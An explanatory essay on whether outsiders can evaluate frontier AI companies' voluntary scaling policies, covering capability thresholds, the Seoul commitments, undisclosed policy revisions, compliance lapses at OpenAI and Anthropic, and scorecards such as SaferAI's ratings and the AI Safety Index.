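# Can outsiders evaluate AI companies' voluntary scaling policies?

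## What scaling policies promise and what there is to evaluate

A scaling policy is a document in which an AI company says what it will do if its models become capable of serious harm. The company describes levels of dangerous ability, commits to testing its models for them, and ties stronger protections to the higher levels. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Lawmakers and researchers often use "safety framework" for any policy of this kind.

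Scaling policies began as voluntary promises. Each company wrote its own policy, ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided whether it had kept its promises. Anyone else who wanted to evaluate those promises had to rely mostly on what the company chose to publish.

### How a policy works

The idea of scaling policies came from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up everything else.

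A policy starts with testing, usually before release and often also during training and after release. The tests have to bring out a model's full capabilities. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score badly on a biology test but still have the knowledge, which a determined user could reach with better prompts or further training. According to METR, seven of the twelve companies address this problem.

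The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a description of the level of ability at which stronger protection becomes necessary. Nine of the twelve policies have such thresholds. Most of the thresholds describe what a person could do with the model's help, while the tests produce scores and expert opinions, so someone at the company has to decide whether the results amount to the ability described.

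If the model has reached the threshold, the company must put the matching safeguards in place. Some limit what users can get out of the model, by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers or watching for suspicious use. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals and run the model without a filter.

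If the safeguards are not ready, the company promises to hold back. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the policies and for halting development in eight. Without this last step, a company could pass a threshold, release the model and add the safeguards later. Companies have retreated from this step. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in a 2026 rewrite, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a grading of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Anthropic as having weakened or voided such pledges.

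### One threshold, seen from outside

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in the version that took effect that October, shows how much an outsider would need to know to evaluate such a policy. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A model would reach one of the policy's thresholds if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background.

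Reaching the threshold would trigger a package of safeguards called ASL-3, after the third of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* says the package includes tighter internal access, better protection of the weights, monitoring of use, and testers trying to break the defences before release. Under the March 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic could deploy a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were enough.

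Suppose Anthropic releases a model under the weaker standard and reports that it has not reached the weapons threshold. To check this, an outsider would first have to know what "significantly" means. Anthropic's baseline is what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year, but this doesn't settle how large an improvement in their chances would count. OpenAI's equivalent threshold, which METR quotes, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. The two companies could therefore get the same results from the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

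The outsider would also need the tests themselves, the scores that Anthropic had decided would count as alarming, and some idea of how hard the testers had tried. There are decent reasons to keep part of this secret, since a detailed account of where a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. Outsiders can still ask about safeguards when a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, but when it announces that a model has not, the secrecy makes it hard for them to tell whether the testing was careful.

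Safeguards are a little easier to evaluate, because any user can try to talk a released model past its refusals, and many do. Internal access controls are harder to check. Anthropic wrote in the same policy that it expected good security to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, but only someone with the staff list could confirm that figure.

### The Seoul commitments

In the first months only a few companies had policies of this kind. More followed after 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to publish one before the next AI summit, in France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits the signatories to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, to explain how they will stay below them, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model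 at all if they cannot stay below them. AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the full text.

Two of the eight numbered paragraphs deal with what outsiders get to see. In paragraph VII the signatories promised public transparency about how they were carrying out the other commitments, except for information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the more detailed material with "trusted actors", including their home governments. The text names nobody to weigh the commercial harm against the public benefit, so in practice each company makes that judgment itself.

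In Paragraph VIII, the signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of the models, the adequacy of the company's framework, and the company's adherence to it. This commits them only to describing outside involvement, so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. The signatories also noted that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but they didn't specify who should be able to do so.

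The Seoul commitments were fairly effective at getting companies to publish policies. Of the twelve companies that now have one, seven first published it in February 2025, the month of the French summit, according to the dates in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version. Those seven were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic had published theirs earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise found that the number of companies with policies more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve.

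The number of published policies then stopped growing. METR counted twelve in December 2025 and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026, although the European Union and California had by then attached legal duties to such documents. Four more organisations had joined the original sixteen signatories, making twenty, and METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows what the other eight had done. 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no such policy. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full framework, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not on METR's list of signatories.

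The signatories expected their approaches to change and promised to be open about the changes and the reasons for them. This openness matters because nobody can judge whether a company kept a promise without knowing which version was in force at the time. Anthropic alone lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies, looking for changes to what a commitment required, and checked whether each company's own account of the revision disclosed them. Of these changes, 64% were missing from the accounts or only partly described, and 30% were missing entirely. Three quarters of the commitments that changed became weaker or disappeared. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

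In March 2025 Meta replaced its policy file with a different one under the same version number, 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that matched the most advanced ones, only models that exceeded them. Two people who downloaded version 1.1 a month apart could therefore have read different commitments.

### Checkability, compliance and adequacy

People who argue about whether a scaling policy is any good are often arguing about different things. *Checkability* is whether an outsider could tell if the company had kept a commitment. *Compliance* is whether the company does what it promised. *Adequacy* is whether the risk would stay acceptable if the company kept every promise.

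A policy can be checkable and perfectly followed but still inadequate. Suppose a company called Northfield promises that before each release it will run a public exam of 200 biology questions and publish the score. If the model gets more than 80% right, Northfield will block every question that contains a name from a published list of pathogens. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the exam and try the names, and they find that Northfield always does what it promised. But a user can get past the filter by describing a pathogen without naming it, so checking that Northfield follows its policy won't make anyone safer.

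In response to criticism, Northfield writes a new policy. It promises not to release any model that could give meaningful help with a weapon unless safeguards make the danger negligible. A company that kept this promise would be fairly safe, but nobody outside Northfield can tell whether Northfield keeps it.

Companies tend to define their thresholds either by benchmark scores or in words. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, once required a model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark of honesty, before deployment. Outsiders can easily check that threshold, but it is hard to see why a model that lies in 49% of cases should count as acceptable. In June 2026 xAI replaced the figure with a general criterion about whether risks are acceptable, with a margin of security, and Zhu found no announcement of the change. The new criterion might support a stricter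 judgement than the old number did, but outsiders can no longer tell. Most companies described their thresholds in words from the start, and METR describes xAI and Magic as unusual in relying on benchmark scores.

The three questions also call for different evidence. Outsiders can mostly judge checkability by reading the policy closely and seeing what the company publishes. To judge compliance, they need records of what tests the staff ran, when, and what they did about the results, which outsiders seldom have. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tried to report how far companies had implemented their frameworks. It rated Anthropic's as substantially implemented based on Anthropic's own answer to a survey, and for Google DeepMind and Meta it could say only that the extent was "not clear". Adequacy is harder still to judge,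 because it requires knowledge of how an attacker would operate and a view about how much risk is acceptable, on which well-informed people disagree.

A bad answer to one question doesn't settle the others either. For example, a company that runs a required test a week late on a harmless model has broken its policy but hasn't put anyone at risk.

### The LeCun test

Sam Bowman of Anthropic proposed a well-known test of a good policy in *The Checklist* (2024), an essay on what the company would need to get right. In his thought experiment, another leading developer adopts a copy of Anthropic's policy as binding and gives responsibility for it to "someone who thinks that AGI safety concerns are mostly bullshit". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas.) If the policy is well written, we should still expect the developer to behave safely, or at least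 be confident that any failure would be "very visible and accountable". Bowman called this the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk from AI.

Bowman compared scaling policies to standards in other fields. A firm that follows a common cybersecurity standard such as SOC 2 probably gets some real protection, even if its managers never expect hackers to target it.

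The test measures how far a policy depends on the goodwill of the people who carry it out. Both of Northfield's policies fail. Under the first, the sceptic would run the biology exam faithfully, block the list of names and release a dangerous model without breaking any rule, so nobody could point to a visible failure. Under the second, the sceptic would briefly consider the danger, conclude that it was negligible and release the model. Anthropic's weapons threshold does better because the sceptic would have to address the comparison with the resources of 2023. The sceptic could still choose how to interpret "significantly", however.

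The test does not measure compliance, since a company might ignore a superb policy, or behave very well under a vague one because its staff are worried and conscientious. The thought experiment also treats the policy as binding, so it leaves out the possibility that the sceptic rewrites it, which is a large omission given the record of revisions. The test also produces no score, and whether "we" feel reassured depends on how dangerous we think the models are, so two careful readers can apply it to the same policy and disagree.

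Passing it would also have drawbacks. The obvious way to constrain a sceptic is to write everything down in detail, but Bowman warned in the same essay that commitments which are too detailed too early may commit a company to "needless costly busywork" because it has guessed wrong about where the important work lies. Rules that are too strict could also force an unjustified pause. Bowman did not expect the problem to ease as models improved. For the level after ASL-3, which would cover models with nearly human-level autonomy, Bowman thought Anthropic would be unable to lay out detailed tests in advance. It would instead promise to write a safety case, a report arguing from evidence that the system is safe in its particular circumstances, and would fix only the broad criteria that the report had to meet. A sceptic who had to write that report and decide whether it was good enough would have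 a great deal of discretion.

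## How the first policies were received, 2023 to 2024

When governments announced the Seoul commitments in May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, had mixed feelings. Stein-Perlman thought a pledge to write scaling policies was more concrete than almost anything else the companies could have pledged. But as far as Stein-Perlman could tell, people noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't, while paying "almost no attention" to what the existing policies said or whether the companies followed them. People might not notice if a company wrote "a basically meaningless RSP" (responsible scaling policy).

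The complaint is that few people read the policies, that few checked whether companies kept to them, and that people debating them only counted which companies had one. Some of this was unfair to the people who had read them.

### The first close readings

Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, spent a few dozen hours on the documents in late 2023 and compared the approach with ISO 31000, a general international standard for managing risk. Under ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. American nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to keep expected core damage to one event in 10,000 years. Anthropic had named no such figure, so nobody could work out whether its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Campos suggested that risk managers, AI experts and forecasters estimate risks such as the yearly chance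 that a given state would steal an ASL-3 model, and publish their methods and results.

Campos also objected to what he called a "white knight clause", under which Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival coming close to causing a global catastrophe.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed Anthropic's policy almost clause by clause at about the same time. He liked a fair amount of it, including the company's promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. He was more worried about the procedure for responding to an alarming test result, which let Anthropic decide that the test had been too cautious and write a new one. He feared that a company in a hurry would find this very tempting. The policy also said that if a released model turned out to be more capable than Anthropic had believed, the company would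 stop adding customers and assess the existing uses for serious risks. Mowshowitz thought it should switch the model off before making that assessment.

In early 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, judged the Anthropic and OpenAI policies against a list of criteria as part of its advice to the US standards agency NIST. It found that neither company had stated how much risk it would accept, and that reasonable people would disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. It favoured numerical thresholds where possible, but admitted that companies might then follow them mechanically instead of using their judgement.

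Campos and the Federation found much the same defect but disagreed about whether the policies would do more good than harm. The Federation called them "net-positive" and wanted to encourage them, while warning that they could make regulation seem less urgent. Campos expected the approach to do harm by default, because it let a company present weak commitments inside a framework that looked strong. The answer depends on what governments and companies would have done without the policies, which a closer reading of the texts would not have shown.

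Only a few people had read the policies carefully and judged their quality. After the British government asked leading companies about their safety policies ahead of its November 2023 summit, Mowshowitz ranked the answers, putting Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and took those from Meta and Inflection as polite refusals. He also noted a common complaint that people who praised or attacked Anthropic's policy hadn't read it, even though it was "highly readable". These early critics were mostly assessing what the companies had written, as there was not yet much conduct to compare it with.

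### GPT-4o and the missing ratings

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to maintain a "Scorecard", a table of its own risk ratings for its models, with no outside grading. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical, both before and after safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower in every category.

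On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o and announced that, under the framework, the model did not score above medium in any category. It published neither the ratings for each category nor the tests behind them. Stein-Perlman pointed this out the following week, in the same comments on the Seoul commitments, and repeatedly afterwards. OpenAI later added a "Risk Scorecard" section to its GPT-4o page, which contained only an overall rating of medium. OpenAI dated the section 8 May, but archived copies show that it appeared between 24 and 26 July. Stein-Perlman was most annoyed that OpenAI was taking credit for following its framework. If the company had said it was behind schedule and explained its plan, that would probably have been fine.

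The full ratings came out in August, in GPT-4o's system card. OpenAI had rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. Stein-Perlman welcomed the card as most of what OpenAI was supposed to publish. The following April, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release, just as we've done for GPT‑4o", although it had published the GPT-4o findings almost three months after that model's release.

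An outsider caught OpenAI breaking its policy, and the company eventually fixed the problem. We don't know whether the complaints made any difference, since OpenAI already published system cards and may have planned this one all along. This was also about the easiest kind of breach to catch, because OpenAI had promised to publish something specific and anyone who looked could see that it was missing.

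The promises about testing were harder to check. In 2023 OpenAI had said it would test versions of a model with extra training for each kind of misuse, to see the worst an attacker could do with it. In a post with the same title as OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, Stein-Perlman reported seeing no mention of this training in the card's sections on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did refer in the card to "custom training where relevant", which may be the same thing, but the phrase lets OpenAI decide where such training was relevant. The press also reported that OpenAI had rushed the tests, which nobody could have learned from the framework.

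### The audits OpenAI promised

OpenAI also promised in the 2023 framework that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the ratings, either by repeating the tests or by reviewing the methods, which should have helped with this. It gave no date for the audits. They would happen when OpenAI's leadership or board asked for one, or as often as its Safety Advisory Group specified, and the leadership appointed that group's members.

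About a year later, Stein-Perlman wrote that no audit seemed to have happened yet. An outsider could not establish more than that, because the group might have chosen a very long interval, or an audit might have taken place in private, as OpenAI had not promised to publish the results. It would have been almost impossible to show that OpenAI had broken the commitment, even though it sounded firm.

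In 2023, OpenAI included audits and safety drills in a short list of accountability measures. It dropped the audits in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which commits the company to working with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In the twelve-item change log at the back, OpenAI discloses that it is giving less priority to safety drills but does not mention the audits.

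The closest thing to the promised audit came later that year, when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI had trained the model for misuse to find out whether an attacker could push it to the "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR studied a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier model, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR considered six urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and part of the sixth.

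The last request was for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR could therefore help improve the tests but couldn't check whether OpenAI had drawn the right conclusion from them. The review's scope was also narrow, since OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review. METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

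### Anthropic's four lapses

In October 2024 Anthropic published a new version of its policy and listed four ways it had fallen short of the old one, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. The list is a useful test of outside scrutiny because we can check whether outsiders had found the lapses first.

Anthropic had completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra time had led to better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. Stein-Perlman had asked in May how the three-month rule should work during training, so at least one reader knew the rule was ambiguous. There is no sign that anyone outside the company knew about the delay. Three days hardly matter, but outsiders would have needed the same internal dates to discover a delay of three months.

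Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Outsiders had a strong hint of this problem because Anthropic had already admitted in its report on Claude 3 that it had probably "substantially under-elicited" that model's capabilities. When Anthropic now said the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, Stein-Perlman didn't believe it. An Anthropic employee then conceded that the under-elicitation had been significant, but said the model was too far below the thresholds for it to matter.

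The old policy also required a safety margin. Tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective computing power below the danger level. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this margin, and it admitted that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. Mowshowitz had doubted in 2023 that capabilities would grow smoothly enough for such margins to be reliable. That was a good criticism, though he could not have known that Anthropic would fail to apply the margin.

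The remaining lapse concerned autonomy. Anthropic had replaced the tasks named in its policy with others it considered better, without updating the policy. Stein-Perlman at first thought that he had already raised this problem and that Anthropic was now misdescribing it. His post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) accused the company of having treated an actual threshold as only a warning line. A commenter on the post then checked the original documents, which said a model would reach the threshold by succeeding at half of "the tasks". On a careful reading, this meant a wide class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. The five tasks listed in an appendix, which the phrase seemed to mean, were only samples from that class. Stein-Perlman apologised and withdrew the accusation.

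The same reader still thought the five tasks made a poor warning line, and arithmetic supports this. A model with an even chance of passing any task in the wider class would pass two or fewer of the five half the time, so the warning could easily fail to go off. Anthropic reduced this risk by counting a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries. The Federation of American Scientists had earlier praised the tasks as "clearly defined". Since both a think tank and one of the most attentive critics misunderstood the threshold, it was probably poorly drafted.

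As far as the record shows, nobody outside Anthropic had correctly identified any of the four as a breach before the company disclosed them. Readers did notice things that Anthropic had left out of its disclosure, such as a security list it had promised in 2023 and never published. One reader also asked whether Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had, but the change got little attention until May 2025, when Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3. The newsletter Obsolete then reported the change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, and a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

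### How much attention there was

Nobody seems to have measured public attention to these policies. No known poll from 2023 or 2024 asked people whether they had heard of them, and there is no known count of press stories. The evidence is anecdotal, such as one well-placed observer's impression that the policies received "almost no attention."

A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, for *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025), that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". If staff had this much trouble learning what their company had promised, it is not surprising that outsiders paid little attention.

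Attention to the policies grew. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported in Fortune that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk, a change OpenAI had listed in its change log. Other groups began to score the policies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, now keeps a public record of changes to the policies and violations of them, which it describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. By 2026 outside readers were arguing about individual deadlines, as in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*.

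### The public, the experts or the documents

It would be odd to blame the public. Most bank customers have never read their bank's accounts, and they don't need to because an auditor has read them.

The experts were better at reading the policies than Stein-Perlman's complaint suggests, but worse at checking whether companies followed them. Stein-Perlman did much of the checking in 2024, in blog posts and comment threads, and got some of it wrong. More people could have helped, but they still would not have found the late tests. Outsiders caught OpenAI's missing ratings because OpenAI had promised to publish something specific. I think most of the blame lies with the other promises, most of which concerned events inside the company and were worded so that the company itself would say whether it had kept them.

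One critic in the discussion of Anthropic's rewrite came to defend the vague language, after first complaining that the new security standard was a set of themes with no firm commitments. The critic ended up largely agreeing with Bowman that detailed commitments made too early can waste effort, but added that strong versions of the looser approach "require external auditing". If companies have good reason to keep their policies flexible, outsiders can't evaluate those policies just by reading them, and someone also has to inspect what the companies do.

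People disagreed about whether any third party could perform such an audit. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that none currently could, and called the idea "a fabricated option". A member of METR replied that this would be a misleading picture. They said METR was short of staff and could not promise thorough tests for every company at short notice, but that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. They added that there were less demanding options than a full evaluation, such as placing a METR employee inside a company to observe how it worked.

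That was in October 2024, and OpenAI started a pilot along these lines in November 2026 with METR and three other outside organisations, announcing it in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. The pilot appeared to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

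## Scorecards that grade companies from public documents

Early critics of scaling policies each had different concerns, so it was hard to compare one critic's view of Anthropic with another's view of OpenAI. A scorecard fixes the criteria in advance and applies them to every company. Several groups have published scorecards, and anyone who wants a quick assessment of a company's policy will probably look at one of their scores.

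### A rubric with no real grades

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* when only four companies had published a policy. Its seven criteria cover adequacy, compliance and checkability, roughly in that order. The first two are whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty. The next three are how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to keep them, and whether the staff who carry out the policy have the power to do so. The last two are whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them, and whether third parties scrutinise the policy.

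Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. One is whether there is a clear chain of reasoning from the policy's tests and thresholds to the conclusion that risk will stay acceptable. The grader gives each criterion a letter from A to F. An A means that "any further improvement would be marginal" and that the company's effort matches the stakes. A company can't earn one just by doing what its competitors do. Alaga and colleagues raise the possibility that an ideal policy would forbid training any frontier model until the company could formally verify that the model was safe. If so, a company that followed every current best practice would still deserve a poor grade.

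They suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill it in as a survey, which would keep the graders independent. They could instead run a Delphi study, in which graders score the policies, meet to discuss their reasons, and then score them again. Or a third party with access to confidential information and key staff could carry out an audit. The choice matters most for the criteria about compliance, because survey respondents who have read only the policy can't say much about whether the staff have the power to enforce it.

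Alaga and colleagues did not grade any actual company, and the sample grades in their paper only illustrate the method. They admitted that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders might struggle to tell six grades apart, and that only a limited number of people could grade credibly. They also did not weight the seven criteria, although they thought it unlikely that all of them mattered equally. Anyone turning the rubric into a ranking would first have to resolve these problems.

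### Twelve policies, 65 criteria

The most detailed attempt at a ranking comes from SaferAI, a French risk management nonprofit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve published policies against 65 criteria. Siméon Campos, a co-author, had criticized Anthropic's first policy in 2023 by comparing it with ISO 31000, and the study in some ways applies that criticism on a larger scale. The criteria come from a framework by Campos and others that borrows from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

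The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who checks. Within each dimension, Stelling and colleagues weighted the criteria by their own judgment of each one's importance.

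Each score is one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A zero means the policy does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the criterion to the highest possible standard. The wording "we may" always scores lower than "we will". One criterion is whether the company has described, at least in words, the most risk it would accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining what that means.

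One researcher scored the first three dimensions and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning. The team published over 100,000 words explaining every score, with quotations and suggested improvements, for policies that total a little over 100 pages.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
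|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
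| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Even the best policy gets only about a third of the marks, and the median is 18%. Stelling and colleagues say this may be natural for such a young field, since they deliberately chose a standard from industries with decades of practice. Some gaps are still striking. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting no more than 1% of attempts to get past them succeed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. This is relevant to METR's review of OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI had the right to approve the published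 version.

Stelling and colleagues included the last row of the table, the "peer ceiling", to answer the objection that the standard is impossible to meet. They calculated it by combining the highest scores that any company had earned on each of the 65 criteria. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

The ceiling is useful, but some of the companies that raise it have little at stake. On 16 of the criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues note that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The third-placed policy is from G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. It scored 90% for its risk committee, where no other company scored above 25%, and 90% for promising yearly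 external audits. SaferAI had helped write that policy, which Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. This doesn't mean the scores are wrong, but it would be surprising if a policy did badly on criteria that its advisers had designed.

### What the percentages leave out

Stelling and colleagues state three limits to their method, the first being that they graded only the policies, so they can't tell whether a company does what it wrote, or does more than that. Their scores will therefore underrate a cautious company with a short policy and overrate a careless one with a long policy. An audit could distinguish the two. Anthropic, for instance, was the only company to score 100% for saying how often it would test its models. It had broken this kind of promise by three days under an earlier version of its policy, and a three-month delay would not have changed the score.

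The second limit is that the criteria measure whether a policy describes a process, so a policy can earn marks for a bad one. Northfield, the imaginary company with the public biology exam, would gain many more marks for its numerical thresholds than it would lose for its easily evaded filter. Among the real companies, OpenAI scored 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group. Another score does reflect some of that group's weakness, since OpenAI got only 50% for having a body that can challenge management, partly because its leaders can decide without the group.

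This limit is serious for anyone who wants to know whether a policy is adequate. Stelling and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect a policy that did well on their 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics, such as the one from Alaga and colleagues, but they don't report testing this. The first question on that rubric is whether the policy would keep risk acceptable, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show whether a threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

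The last limit is that scoring needs judgement. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion, and the difference is worth 25 points. Publishing all the reasoning helps, because readers who disagree with a score can see how the graders reached it.

The scale makes the first limit easy to forget. It refers to "evidence of partial implementation" at 50% and to implementation that "appears thorough" at 75%, although the graders looked only at documents. SaferAI's 2025 ratings, which also used 65 criteria, covered what companies had written down. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) has a headline about what companies do, and it described a 100% score as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in exemplary fashion.

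### Grading conduct: the White House commitments

Another way to grade companies is to look for evidence that they kept a set of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented at the AIES conference on AI ethics in 2025. They examined eight commitments that the Biden administration had secured from AI companies. Fifteen companies signed in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments predate almost all the scaling policies but cover some of the same subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting safety results.

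Because the commitments did not say what would count as keeping them, Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 indicators, each quoting the original text, and scored every company yes or no on each. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A "no" meant that they had found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had broken its word. Only one of the eight commitments had required companies to report anything to the public.

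OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was about 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none got full marks. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the main text, but only 17% fits the scores reported for individual companies. Some of the zeros are hard to interpret, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail and several signatories mostly do not develop models. Wang and colleagues reply that each of the three indicators was publicly satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

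High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got 100% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the sixteen make models that produce either, and the other eight passed because they had nothing to label. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues mention this case. They gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because the White House had not said how much was enough.

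### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute leaves more to its reviewers' judgment. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June and passed it to seven reviewers, who gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

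The reviewers had no instructions on how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2. OpenAI had 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Mistral was last with 0.33.

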